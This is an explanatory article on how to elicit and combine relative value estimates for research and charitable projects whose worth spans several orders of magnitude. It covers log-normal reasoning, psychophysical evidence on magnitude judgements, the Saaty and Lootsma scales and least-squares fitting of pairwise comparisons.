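# Eliciting relative value when impact estimates span several orders of magnitude

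## What a relative value estimate is, and why the range of sizes matters

A relative value estimate states how many times as valuable one item is as another. Funders, charity evaluators and researchers make such estimates when they have to compare things that share no common measure, such as a software tool and a philosophy paper. The subject draws on psychology for how well people judge magnitudes, and on statistics and decision theory for how to combine rough judgements and act on them. Research is especially hard to compare because its value varies so widely. One project may be 3 times as valuable as another or 3,000 times, and the person making the estimate often cannot tell which.

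Suppose a funder has two applications for $100,000 each. One team wants to build a new method for testing whether AI systems deceive their users, and the other wants to survey existing methods. The new method looks better. If it is worth 3 times as much as the survey, the funder should prefer it, but not by a lot. The survey would be the better buy at $30,000, doubts about the first team could reverse the choice, and a funder with enough money might sensibly pay for both. If the new method is worth 3,000 times as much, the survey would have to cost about $33 to be as good a buy. The funder should then offer the first team more than it asked for, look for similar projects, and spend a substantial amount on checking the estimate. Even if the method has only a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 3,000 times as much as the survey, and is worthless otherwise, its expected value (the average of the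 possible values weighted by their probabilities) is still 30 times the survey's.

GiveWell (2026), which recommends grants in global health, uses its estimates in much this way, mainly to find large differences. When two grants come out close, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record. Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026.

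### The basic terms

*Relative value* is the value of one item divided by the value of another. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so the funder's two cases are exactly three orders of magnitude apart.

A *reference item* is the item whose value someone sets to 1, so that every other item's value is a multiple of it. GiveWell's reference, or benchmark, is the good done by giving a dollar in cash to people living in poverty, counting only the rise in what they consume. As of May 2026, GiveWell required programmes to do an estimated 6 times as much good per dollar. The choice of reference matters because revising its value changes every multiple. Until November 2025, GiveWell based its benchmark on the cash transfers of one charity, GiveDirectly. New research then led it to rate those transfers three to four times as highly as before. If the benchmark had risen with them, a programme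 at 10 times the benchmark would have dropped to about 3 times, even though the programme itself had not changed. GiveWell instead defined the benchmark by the cost of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, which kept its value nearly the same.

*Counterfactual value* is the difference an item made compared with what would have happened without it. *Relative value functions* (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, 2023) gives the example of electing a presidential candidate, which can be valued only in comparison with electing another candidate. When several people are each necessary to a result, counterfactual value credits each of them with all of it. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021), Nuño Sempere estimated that a review of AI alignment charities had moved between $100,000 and $1 million in donations. The reviewer, the donors and the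 charities were each necessary, so each could claim the whole effect, and the total would be three times what occurred. Sempere instead gave the reviewer one third, which is the share given by the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides credit so that the shares add up to the whole.

An estimate is *ex ante* if the judge makes it before the outcome is known and *ex post* if the judge makes it after. The two can differ greatly for the same project. One of the prize winners described a team that had explored founding an alternative-meat company. Ex ante, Sempere gave it a 1% to 10% chance of producing a company worth $0.5 million to $10 million. Ex post, no company existed, and he put the project's impact between nothing and two excellent blog posts. Neither figure is a mistake, but someone deciding what to fund next needs the ex ante kind. Sempere declined to give an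 ex ante estimate for another project, a hiring round, because the answer would depend on how much the estimator knew and how good their judgement was.

### Why ask for a ratio

Health economists can count quality-adjusted life years, but research has no unit that everyone accepts, and forcing unlike things into one unit can destroy information that people have. *Relative value functions* illustrates this with money. Suppose someone estimates that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 quality-adjusted life *minutes* to an average person, and that $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500. The ranges overlap almost completely, and a reader who treated them as independent would conclude that there is about a one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. If asked for the ratio directly, the same estimator would say that $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as $1. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from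 converting dollars to minutes, which the ratio does not require.

Questions about ratios are also easier to answer. The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that asking how much better A is than B is more concrete than asking for the value of A. That seems right for similar items, but unlike items are still hard to compare. When the institute's example moves from dollars to small risks of death, the range for the ratio spans at least three orders of magnitude.

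Since only the ratios matter, the unit can be arbitrary. *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026), by an adviser to AI safety donors, uses a unit of a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future per $5 billion spent. The adviser chose $5 billion so that many decent opportunities would fall between 1 and 20. The post's worked examples, some with placeholder numbers, range from 0.0025 for an old lower bound on large-scale biosecurity spending to 75 for a marginal donation to a congressional campaign. Using $10 billion instead would double both figures and leave their ratio at 30,000.

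### A scale for research outputs

Sempere's *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* (2020) was an early attempt to put research on such a scale. He rated the online writing of Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting and estimation, in Quality Adjusted Research Papers (QARPs). He described the unit as arbitrary and ad hoc, and defined it with examples.

| Kind of output | Value in QARPs | Base-10 logarithm | Example |
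|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly thoughtful blog comment | 0.0001 to 0.001 | −4 to −3 | A comment on a forum post |
| Particularly good blog post | 0.01 | −2 | A post on extinguishing coal seam fires |
| Fairly valuable paper | 0.1 | −1 | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
| Particularly valuable paper | 1 | 0 | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| Research agenda | 10 to 100 | 1 to 2 | The Global Priorities Institute's agenda |
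| Bestseller on a valuable topic | 100 to 1,000 or more | 2 to 3 or more | *Superintelligence* |
| Foundational paper | 1,000 or more | 3 or more | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

Sempere counted six orders of magnitude, from 0.001 to 1,000, but including the lowest entry makes it seven. The numbers give more than a ranking because he tested them as exchange rates. He would probably trade each example for ten of the kind before it, or ten of that kind for the example. Using a reference unit meant he didn't have to compare every project with every other, and working in tenfold steps let him avoid the nearly unanswerable question of how many blog comments are worth as much as Shannon's paper.

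But errors multiply from step to step. If the true factor at each of six steps is 5 and the judge says 10 every time, the top of the scale will be 64 times too high relative to the bottom. When Sempere revised the scale in 2021, he was more confident about the order of the levels than about the factors of ten between them, which he called a work in progress.

The wide scale also let a single project dominate the result. Sempere rated the estimation software Guesstimate at 10 to 100 QARPs or more, which outweighed everything else on the list combined. With Guesstimate removed, the next project outweighed the rest. He based the Guesstimate figure on a guess at the average worth of the roughly 17,000 models people had built with it, so the figure is no more reliable than that guess. Gooen objected that the exercise was short and included no interviews with anyone the work might have influenced.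 Gooen also argued that small experimental posts could have had a high expected value even if little came of them.

### Logarithms and the log-normal distribution

The third column of the table shows the same values on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Going from 1 to 10 is one step, as is going from 100 to 1,000. The scale suits quantities that are products of several factors, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms.

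Sempere thought that a project's value is the product of many factors, such as the number of people it affects, the chance that it succeeds, and the chance that nobody else would have solved the problem. The product of many independent factors tends towards a *log-normal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, argue that multiplicative causes are far more common in science than additive ones. One of their examples is insulin in rats' blood, which researchers had reported as 296 ± 172 picomoles per litre. If these levels followed a bell curve, 4% of the rats would have negative insulin levels. Limpert and Stahel describe the same data as 256 "times or divided by" 1.71. Applying the factor twice in each direction gives a range of 87 to 753 for 95% of the rats, all of it physically possible.

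*My cost effectiveness unit* gives a rule for how quickly ranges widen when factors multiply. If an estimate is the product of *n* independent log-normal factors, and the judge is uncertain about each by a multiple of *q* in either direction, the judge is uncertain about the product by a multiple of *q* raised to the power √*n* in either direction. Four factors, each uncertain by a multiple of 10 in either direction, give a product uncertain by a multiple of 100 in either direction, so its range spans four orders of magnitude.

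The log-normal distribution fits research less well than it fits insulin. A project's value has only a few factors, and they may depend on each other. When Sempere multiplied his 0-to-4 ratings together, the results clashed with his intuitions, so he switched to a different formula. A log-normal quantity also cannot be zero or negative, but he later judged that one organisation's hiring round had done net harm by using up applicants' time. The distribution is therefore a poor model for a project that might do harm, though it is a reasonable first model for one that surely has positive value.

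Its main lesson for a funder concerns the gap between the median and the mean. For a log-normal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean is higher because errors are lopsided on the ordinary scale: starting from 10, a tenfold overshoot adds 90 and a tenfold undershoot takes away only 9.

Suppose a judge says a project is worth between 1 and 100 times as much as the reference item, and intends this as a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the value is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 100. (Guesstimate's *Input types* page defines log-normal ranges the same way.) We can calculate the mean in three steps.

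1. The median is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale: √(1 × 100) = 10.
2. The ends of a 90% range lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the midpoint, so σ = ln(100/1) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 4.605 ÷ 3.290 = 1.40.
3. σ²/2 = 0.98 and exp(0.98) = 2.66, so the mean is 10 × 2.66, or about 27.

Now let the judge say 1 to 10,000.

1. The median is √(1 × 10,000) = 100.
2. σ = ln(10,000/1) ÷ 3.290 = 9.210 ÷ 3.290 = 2.80.
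3. σ²/2 = 3.92 and exp(3.92) is about 50, so the mean is about 5,000.

The bottom of the range is unchanged, but the median is ten times higher and the mean nearly 190 times higher. A funder who ranks projects by expected value will therefore care a great deal about the top of the range, which is the part the judge probably knows least about.

This happens because the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the total or the average. In the 1-to-100 case, values above 100 have a 5% chance of occurring but contribute about 40% of the mean. In the 1-to-10,000 case, values above 10,000 are just as likely but contribute about 88% of the mean, and in that case the project has a more than 90% chance of being worth less than its expected value.

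The *geometric mean* of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, while their ordinary average is 50.5. It is popular for combining judgements because it keeps one huge answer from dominating the result. For a log-normal distribution it equals the median, so it describes a typical value and can be far below the expected value.

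*Calibration* is how closely people's estimates match the truth. If a judge is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the true value, and projects they rate at 100 times the reference item are worth about 100 times as much on average.

### Where a stated ratio can go wrong

An estimate that project A is worth 60 times project B can be wrong by a large factor because of how the question was asked, who judged it, how the estimate was fitted, or uncertainty about the world. Readers should consider each source of error separately because each needs a different remedy.

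The question may be ambiguous. Sempere later asked six researchers to compare pieces of research, and some were unsure what "value" meant (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, 2022). He concluded that he should have told them whether to judge counterfactual, Shapley or total value. When a result depends on all three of its contributors, that choice alone changes an answer by a factor of 3.

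A judge can also be inconsistent. A commenter on *Relative value functions* admitted they might well value an apple and a banana at five cherries each, and then say that an apple is worth two bananas. More comparisons and judges can average out such random slips, but not a bias that all the judges share.

Fitting combines conflicting answers into one number. In an example from Sempere's 2022 post, B is worth 60 times as much as A by one chain of comparisons, 20 times as much by a second chain, and 25 times as much by direct comparison. The geometric mean is about 31, whereas the ordinary average would be 35 and the median 25. These differences are small compared with a factor of 3,000, but they grow as the answers spread out.

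Uncertainty about future events also widens the estimates. Another commenter, replying to the 2022 post, had little intuition for the ex post impact of research, because most of it depends on whether very specific things happen, such as one funder reading a report and changing a decision, or a theory coming out before a more dangerous rival. Even a consistent judge answering a clear question would have to give a wide range before those events happen.

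## Ways of asking for a ratio

A judge who thinks one project is worth 2,000 times as much as another can report that only if the question allows a ratio that large. Some common question formats cap the ratio at 9 or 99. Others have no cap, but people's answers shift with the range of items they see, the item they compare against, and the examples in the instructions. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to judge sounds, lights and weights. The value of research is harder to judge than any of these, so funders have little reason to expect smaller distortions.

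### Free magnitude estimation

The respondent sees one item at a time and gives it a positive number proportional to how large or strong it seems. The scale has no unit, maximum or reference item. If one project gets 4 and another gets 200, the analyst concludes that the second is worth 50 times as much.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens used this method in the 1950s to measure sensation. He held that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations, which implies a power law:

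perceived magnitude = k × (physical intensity)^β

Here k depends only on the unit, and the exponent β depends on the sense. For the length of a line β is 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. For the brightness of a patch of light it is 0.33, so the light has to become about eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For electric shock it is 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong.

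The exponents partly reflect the range of stimuli the experimenters chose. Poulton (1967), in *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, compared 21 exponents and found that wider ranges went with smaller exponents (a rank correlation of −0.60). The lights covered a millionfold range and the shocks only a threefold one. Under the power law, the strongest light gets a number about 95 times that of the weakest, and the strongest shock about 47 times that of the weakest. The physical ranges therefore differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but the calculated ranges of answers differ by a factor of only 2. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1997), in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities*, report that the answers in 21 studies by Stevens and his associates spanned 1.53 orders of magnitude on average, or about 34 to 1.

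Psychologists disagree about why. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian think that each sense maps all the intensities it can handle onto roughly the same range of sensation, which would make the exponents properties of the senses. Poulton suspected that the exponents might be artifacts of the experiments, because they barely predicted how intense people thought the strongest possible sensation of each kind would be. If Poulton is right, a funder who shows respondents a set of projects may learn more about how they like to spread their numbers than about how much the projects differ in value.

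The limit of 34 to 1 does not hold for everything. Rubin (1976), in *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum*, found that judgements of how often words occur in English spanned 3.83 orders of magnitude, or nearly 7,000 to 1. The value of research is probably more like word frequency than like brightness, because people judge it by thinking rather than through a sense organ. So respondents may be able to use a wide range of numbers, though those numbers could still be wrong.

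The order of the items matters too. In an experiment by Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, 20 students judged the areas of triangles after reading instructions to consider each one without worrying about their earlier answers. Half began with the five smallest triangles and half with the five largest. Using geometric means, the students who began small rated the large triangles 46 times as big as the small ones, and those who began large rated them only 20 times as big. (The true factor was 512.)

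Letting people choose any number also allows absurd answers. Poulton asked 305 people to write down a number for the most intense shock, light, noise or other sensation they could experience, without giving them a unit or reference. The median for shock was about 1,000, but one person judging cold wrote infinity and one judging brightness wrote 10^100. Poulton left both out of the geometric means. Including the 10^100 would have raised the brightness group's geometric mean several hundredfold, so even a geometric mean offers limited protection against answers that extreme.

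### Comparing two items

In a ratio comparison, the respondent sees two items and says how many times better, larger or stronger one is than the other. California State University, Fullerton's *Instructions for Ratios of Occupational Prestige* asks people to compare occupations such as physician and plumber. An answer of 100 means the two are equally prestigious, 200 means the first is twice as prestigious, and 12.5 means the first is one eighth as prestigious.

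Fagot and Pokorny (1989), in *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, had 12 people judge weights and tones both singly and in pairs. Once the analysis had cancelled out the bias from the reference item in the paired judgments, a power law accounted for 94% of their variation for weights, compared with 83% for single judgments. For tones, the figures were 92% and 89%.

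That bias was large. The loudest of the nine tones had about 250 times the sound pressure of the quietest. The exponent was 0.26 with a fairly quiet reference tone, 0.42 with a middling one and 0.39 with a fairly loud one. These exponents imply that the loudest tone sounded 4, 10 and 9 times as loud as the quietest, although the tones and the listeners were the same. The exponent also depended on the form of the answer. It was 0.29 when listeners had to express the tone as a fraction of the reference and 0.41 when they had to express it as a multiple. Fagot and Pokorny then allowed each reference one bias for louder tones and another for quieter ones, and the three exponents moved to between 0.35 and 0.38. An analyst can make this correction only with several reference items, and could not detect the problem from answers that all used the same one.

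People also favour round numbers. Someone who thinks "somewhere around 37" will probably say 30, 40 or 50. If respondents use only numbers such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, rounding to the nearest one on a logarithmic scale changes an answer by a factor of up to 1.6. If they use only powers of ten, the factor can reach 3.2. This hardly matters when a respondent's uncertainty runs from 3 to 3,000, but it matters a lot when the funder is choosing between projects valued at 2 and 4 times the reference.

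### Whether the answers are true ratios

Stevens assumed that if someone said "six times as loud", the sensation was six times as great. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested this using conditions that Louis Narens had worked out. Ten listeners, including the two experimenters, adjusted a tone until it sounded two, three or six times as loud as another. They also doubled a tone's loudness and then tripled the result, and did the same in the opposite order.

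Whether people doubled or tripled first made no detectable difference in 17 of 19 tests, so they seem to apply "twice" and "three times" consistently. But in 16 of those 17 cases, doubling and tripling produced a different tone from "six times as loud". The two-step tone was typically about 5 decibels louder, a factor of about 1.4 by the usual rule that loudness doubles every 10 decibels. On average, it was louder even than the tone people chose for "seven times as loud". Ellermeier and Faulhammer conclude that people have a ratio scale for loudness, but that the numbers they use are not the true ratios.

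People may not be judging ratios at all. In *Malleability of "ratio" judgments of occupational prestige*, Hardin and Birnbaum asked people for both the ratio and the difference in prestige between occupations. The numbers 2 and 1 have a larger ratio than 10 and 8 but a smaller difference, so someone who judged both ratios and differences would put the pairs of occupations in two different orders. The two sets of answers came out in nearly the same order, which suggests that people make a single comparison and report it on whatever scale the instructions describe. Hardin and Birnbaum also gave different groups different example ratios, and found that the judgements changed with the examples.

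If that is right, someone who says "100 times" may mean only "far more", and may have taken the size of the number from the examples. A form whose examples are 2 and 5 could then produce much smaller ratios than one whose examples are 10 and 1,000. The answers would still be good evidence of which project people think is better, but weaker evidence of how much better, which is what relative value estimates are meant to measure.

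### The 1-to-9 scale and the ladder of reference items

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for decisions with several criteria, avoids very large numbers. The respondent treats the lesser of two items as the unit and says how many times as important the other is, using a whole number from 1 to 9. Each number has a verbal equivalent, such as 1 for equal importance, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme. In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty (1999) justifies the limit by saying that people sort intensities into high, medium and low, and can divide each of those the same way, which makes nine levels.

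The ceiling causes problems even with moderate ratios. Suppose a judge thinks that A is worth 5 times B and that B is worth 5 times C. A should then be worth 25 times C, but the largest permitted answer is 9, so the judge's answers will be inconsistent even though the underlying views are not. Lootsma objected to the scale on similar grounds in *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant*, arguing that it introduces inconsistencies that are not in the decision maker's mind.

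Saaty's solution was to compare only similar items and to link the groups with an item that appears in both, which amounts to a ladder of reference items. He illustrates it with the volumes of fruit:

1. In the first group, a lime is 0.65 ÷ 0.07 = 9.3 times as big as an unripe cherry tomato.
2. In the second, a honeydew melon is 0.70 ÷ 0.08 = 8.75 times as big as the lime.
3. In the third, an oblong watermelon is 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 times as big as the honeydew.

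Multiplying the steps gives a watermelon about 488 times as big as the tomato, though nobody compared the two directly. Saaty thought most decisions would need one or two groups and a few might need three or four. Four groups can cover ratios up to 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561, which is enough for a ratio of 3,000. Sempere's scale of research outputs spans seven orders of magnitude and would need eight groups.

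At each step of a ladder, the analyst can ask for any ratio instead of a whole number up to 9, and the respondent still compares only similar items. But the analyst has to find the intermediate items. This is easy with fruit but harder with research, where the analyst must choose projects that are suitably spaced in value before knowing what any of them is worth. Errors also multiply from step to step, as they did in Sempere's scale. The loudness experiment shows that two steps can give a different result from one direct comparison, even when people take each step consistently.

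### Lootsma's geometric scale

Lootsma (1993), in *Context-Related Scaling of Human Judgement in the Multiplicative AHP, SMART, and ELECTRE*, keeps the verbal answers but converts them to powers of two. The grades run from 0 to 8 in each direction, and each grade doubles the ratio. "Somewhat more desirable" is grade 2, a ratio of 4. "More desirable" is 16, "much more desirable" is 64 and "vastly more desirable" is 256. The odd-numbered grades are for people who hesitate between two phrases. The ratio assigned to a phrase depends heavily on the scale, and a "very strong" preference is 7 on Saaty's scale but 256 on Lootsma's.

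Saaty's and Lootsma's scales both start from Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a fixed percentage of it. Each noticeable step therefore multiplies the stimulus by the same factor but raises the sensation by an equal amount. Saaty numbered the sensations, which gave 1, 2, 3, while Lootsma numbered the stimuli, which gave 1, 2, 4. A funder who wants to know how much more good a project does, rather than how much better it feels, has reason to prefer Lootsma's numbers.

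Lootsma's ratios, however, compare distances from a limit. In one of his examples, a buyer is considering cars between 20,000 and 40,000 Dutch guilders. A car at 40,000 counts as 64 times as expensive as one at 20,300, because Lootsma compares the amounts above the 20,000 minimum, although the actual price ratio is about 2. If the minimum had been 15,000, the same two cars would have had a different ratio. Relative values have to be measured from zero, so anyone using these grades should make clear that "64 times" refers to the whole value of an item.

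The choice of scale can also decide which option wins. In *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009) compared seven conversion scales on problems that included a compromise option. With a geometric scale, the compromise never won when they added the weighted scores and rarely won when they multiplied them. It won most often when they used a logarithmic scale and multiplied the scores.

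### Dividing 100 units

The respondent sees all the items together and splits 100 units among them in proportion to their value. Market researchers use similar tasks to measure brand preferences. Unlike pairwise answers, these answers can't contradict each other, because the ratio of A to C on a single list always equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C.

Dividing 100 units among items measures the least valuable items poorly. With two items and whole units, the largest finite ratio a respondent can express is 99 to 1. Moving one unit from a 50–50 split changes the ratio from 1 to 1.04, but moving one unit from a 98–2 split changes it from 49 to 99. The method is therefore most precise when the items are nearly equal, where precision matters least to a funder looking for large differences. Giving an item zero units is worse, since it implies an infinite ratio. With 20 items that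 each get at least one unit, the largest possible ratio falls to 81 to 1.

Respondents may also confuse the task with dividing a budget. Someone who thinks one project is worth 50 times another could still sensibly split a grant 70–30, because the better project may have little use for more money.

### Marking a logarithmic line

One way to ask for a ratio is to show the respondent a logarithmic line, on which 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally far apart. The reference item is at 1, and the respondent marks where another item belongs. On a line 20 centimetres long, each factor of ten takes up 5 centimetres, so a slip of 5 millimetres anywhere on the line changes the answer by a factor of about 1.26. Respondents can mark a ratio of 3,000 as easily as a ratio of 3.

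Respondents have to understand that the line is logarithmic. Its midpoint is 100, but someone who reads it as an ordinary ruler will take the midpoint for about 5,000, a 50-fold error. Respondents may also favor the printed numbers when marking the line, just as people favor round numbers when answering aloud. If people tend to spread their answers over the available range, extending the line to a million could lead them to mark higher values. A cautious analyst would give some respondents a longer line and check whether the ratios change.

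### Scores in which each step is a fixed multiple

Scores can do the same job as the line without a drawing. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes how 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, scored world problems on three factors, with every two points representing a factor of ten.

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort on it.
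- Neglectedness is higher when fewer people and less money already go to the problem.

Suppose solving one problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%, for a scale score of 14. The world spends $10 million a year on this problem (8 points), and doubling that would solve 1% of it (4 points), for a total of 26. Solving another problem would save 10 million years of healthy life each year (10 points). It receives $10 billion a year (2 points), and doubling that would solve 10% of it (6 points), for a total of 18. The 8-point gap means an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good on the first problem.

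Adding the points is valid because they are logarithms and because the units cancel. *Against neglectedness* multiplies three factors: good done per share of the problem solved, share solved per percentage increase in resources, and percentage increase per extra unit of resources. This works only if the scorer means the same problem each time. Someone who takes the scale from "global health" and the spending from "malaria" will get a meaningless total.

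The sum also assumes that the effect of doubling the effort shows what one extra dollar would do. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, a straight-line calculation understates the effect of that dollar by a factor of 1.44. This factor is the same for every problem, so it cancels out when problems are compared. The error remains if only one of two problems has a threshold below which money achieves nothing. *Against neglectedness* also objects that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

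The scales can understate a ratio when a value falls beyond their ends. 80,000 Hours says the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000. But the neglectedness table stops at 0 points for $100 billion, so a scorer who stays within it will record a gap of 6 points, which represents a ratio of 1,000.

Uncertainty builds up across the three scores as well. If each is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction, by the rule for multiplied factors. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a gap of 4 points (100 times) but treats a gap of 3 points (nominally 32 times) as more of a close call. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the published scores made risks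 from AI over 1,000 times as promising to work on as health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours says that some of its scores imply gaps of 10,000 times and that it does not believe them, because it may have made mistakes and because work on problems that look unimportant may turn out to be useful in unforeseeable ways.

### Three items worth 1, 30 and 2,000

Suppose a judge knows that a blog post is worth 1, a paper 30 and a research programme 2,000, and answers as accurately as each way of asking allows.

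| Form of question | Blog post | Paper | Research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 1-to-9 scale, all three pairs | 1 | 4.3 | 19 |
| 1-to-9 scale, with two extra items as a ladder | 1 | 30 | 1,920 |
| Lootsma's scale, all three pairs | 1 | 16 | 512 |
| 100 whole units, none left at zero | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Logarithmic line, marks within 5 mm | 1 | 24 to 38 | 1,590 to 2,520 |
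| Logarithmic line, marks at the nearest power of ten | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Scores, two points per factor of ten | 1 | 32 | 3,160 |

The true ratios are 30 for paper to post, 67 for programme to paper and 2,000 for programme to post, so a judge using the 1-to-9 scale has to answer 9 to all three. Taking the geometric mean of each item's answers, and counting its comparison with itself as 1, gives 0.23 for the post, 1 for the paper and 4.33 for the programme. Dividing by 0.23 gives the values in the table. The order is still correct, but a programme worth 2,000 posts now appears to be a good buy only if it costs no more than about 19 times as much as a post.

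A ladder fixes this if the analyst can find one item worth 5 and another worth 250. The judge then answers 5, 6, 8 and 8, which multiply to 1,920. The small error comes from rounding 250 ÷ 30 = 8.3 down to 8. On Lootsma's scale the nearest answers are 32, 64 and 256. The first two are nearly right and would multiply to 2,048, but the third, the direct comparison between programme and post, is capped at 256, which lowers the fitted value to 512.

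The exact shares of 100 units would be 98.47 for the programme, 1.48 for the paper and 0.05 for the post. A judge who avoids zeros will answer 98, 1 and 1, which makes the paper and the post look equally valuable. Answering 98, 2 and 0 distinguishes them but gives the post no value. The judge would need 2,031 units to give the post one whole unit in the right proportion.

On the 20-centimetre line, the paper belongs 7.4 centimetres from the left and the programme 16.5. The line preserves both ratios as accurately as the judge can place a mark, unless the judge marks the nearest printed number instead. But it gives no sense of amounts, because the programme's mark is only a little more than twice as far along as the paper's, while it would take 67 papers to match the programme.

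## Turning many comparisons into one scale

A judge who compares 15 research outputs two at a time produces a list of ratios that are rarely consistent with one another. To turn the list into one value per item, an analyst has to assume something about how judges make mistakes, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere's method spread Gavin Leech's answers over 12.6 orders of magnitude, while Moss's method spread the same answers over about 8.7.

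### Moss's log-linear model

Moss assumes that a judge reports a true ratio multiplied by a random error. The ratio is true to the judge's own opinion, which may be wrong. The symbol η(i) denotes the value the judge really places on item i.

1. The stated ratio d(i,j) equals η(i)/η(j) × exp(σε). Here ε is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the errors.
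2. Taking natural logarithms turns the division into a subtraction: log d(i,j) = β(i) − β(j) + σε, where β is the logarithm of η.
3. Adding the same constant to every β changes none of the differences, so the analyst has to fix one item at β = 0, which gives it a value of 1. Moss fixed *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Sempere's reference item.
4. The analyst then chooses the other βs to make the squared gaps between log d(i,j) and β(i) − β(j) as small as possible in total. This is ordinary linear regression.
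5. Raising e to the power of each β gives the values.

Leech, for example, said that Shannon's paper was worth 1,000 times as much as the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda. The fitted βs are about 8 and 3, so the ratio between them is roughly e^5, or 150. Leech's other answers lowered the fitted ratio.

The model assumes that an answer is as likely to be double the true ratio as half of it, which is reasonable for ratios. It also assumes that an answer of 2,000 is as reliable as an answer of 2, which is harder to believe.

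### Why the comparisons have to connect

Suppose a judge compares three papers with one another and two software tools with each other, but never a paper with a tool. Multiplying the value of both tools by 1,000 would fit the answers equally well, so the regression has no single solution. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017) state in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* that the solution is unique, apart from the choice of unit, exactly when a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. One comparison between a paper and a tool would be enough here, though the exchange rate between papers and tools would then depend on that single answer.

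Connecting 15 items takes at least 14 comparisons. With exactly 14, there is only one route between any two items, so every answer fits perfectly and the analyst learns nothing about the judge's errors. Leech gave 36 answers, 22 more than the minimum. The extra answers create loops, which let the analyst check whether two routes between the same items give the same ratio. Sempere's app sorted the items as it went, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Moss sees no statistical reason to prevent such cycles.

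### σ as a measure of inconsistency

The gaps between a judge's answers and the fitted scale give an estimate of σ. Moss estimated σ at between 0.86 and 1.04 for five of the six researchers. A σ of 0.87 means that a typical answer differs from the judge's own scale by a factor of e^0.87, or 2.4. Leech's σ was 2.22, which corresponds to a factor of 9.

This is surprising, because Leech had tried especially hard to be consistent, and Sempere thought he had mostly succeeded. A few extreme answers explain it. One route through his comparisons made two items differ by a factor of 10, and another made them differ by a factor of 50,000. When Moss removed four answers, Leech's σ fell to 0.87, which implies that those four had contributed about 87% of the squared error. Removing the worst-fitting answers makes any judge look more consistent, so 0.87 slightly understates his inconsistency. Moss advises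 judges not to aim for consistency. Someone who works out each answer from earlier ones gives the analyst less independent evidence.

A judge with a low σ can still be inaccurate. Someone who always reported the square root of the true ratio, answering 10 when it was 100 and 100 when it was 10,000, would have a σ of zero.

### A loop that gives both 400 and 33

Misha Yagudin, another of the six, valued item K at 2 times J, L at 100 times K, and M at 2 times L. Multiplying these ratios makes M worth 400 times J, but when asked to compare M with J directly, Yagudin valued M at 33 times J.

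The two figures differ by a factor of 12.1. If the analyst has only these four answers and weights them equally, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly on the logarithmic scale. It divides each of the three answers in the chain by 1.87, the fourth root of 12.1, and multiplies the direct answer by the same factor.

| Comparison | Yagudin's answer | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| K to J | 2 | 1.07 |
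| L to K | 100 | 54 |
| M to L | 2 | 1.07 |
| M to J | 33 | 62 |

Bozóki and Tsyganok prove that you can get the same result by working out the items' values from every smallest set of comparisons that still connects all the items, then taking each item's geometric mean across the sets. This loop has four such sets, each leaving out one answer. The set without the direct answer gives 400, and the other three each give 33. The fourth root of 400 × 33 × 33 × 33 is 62.

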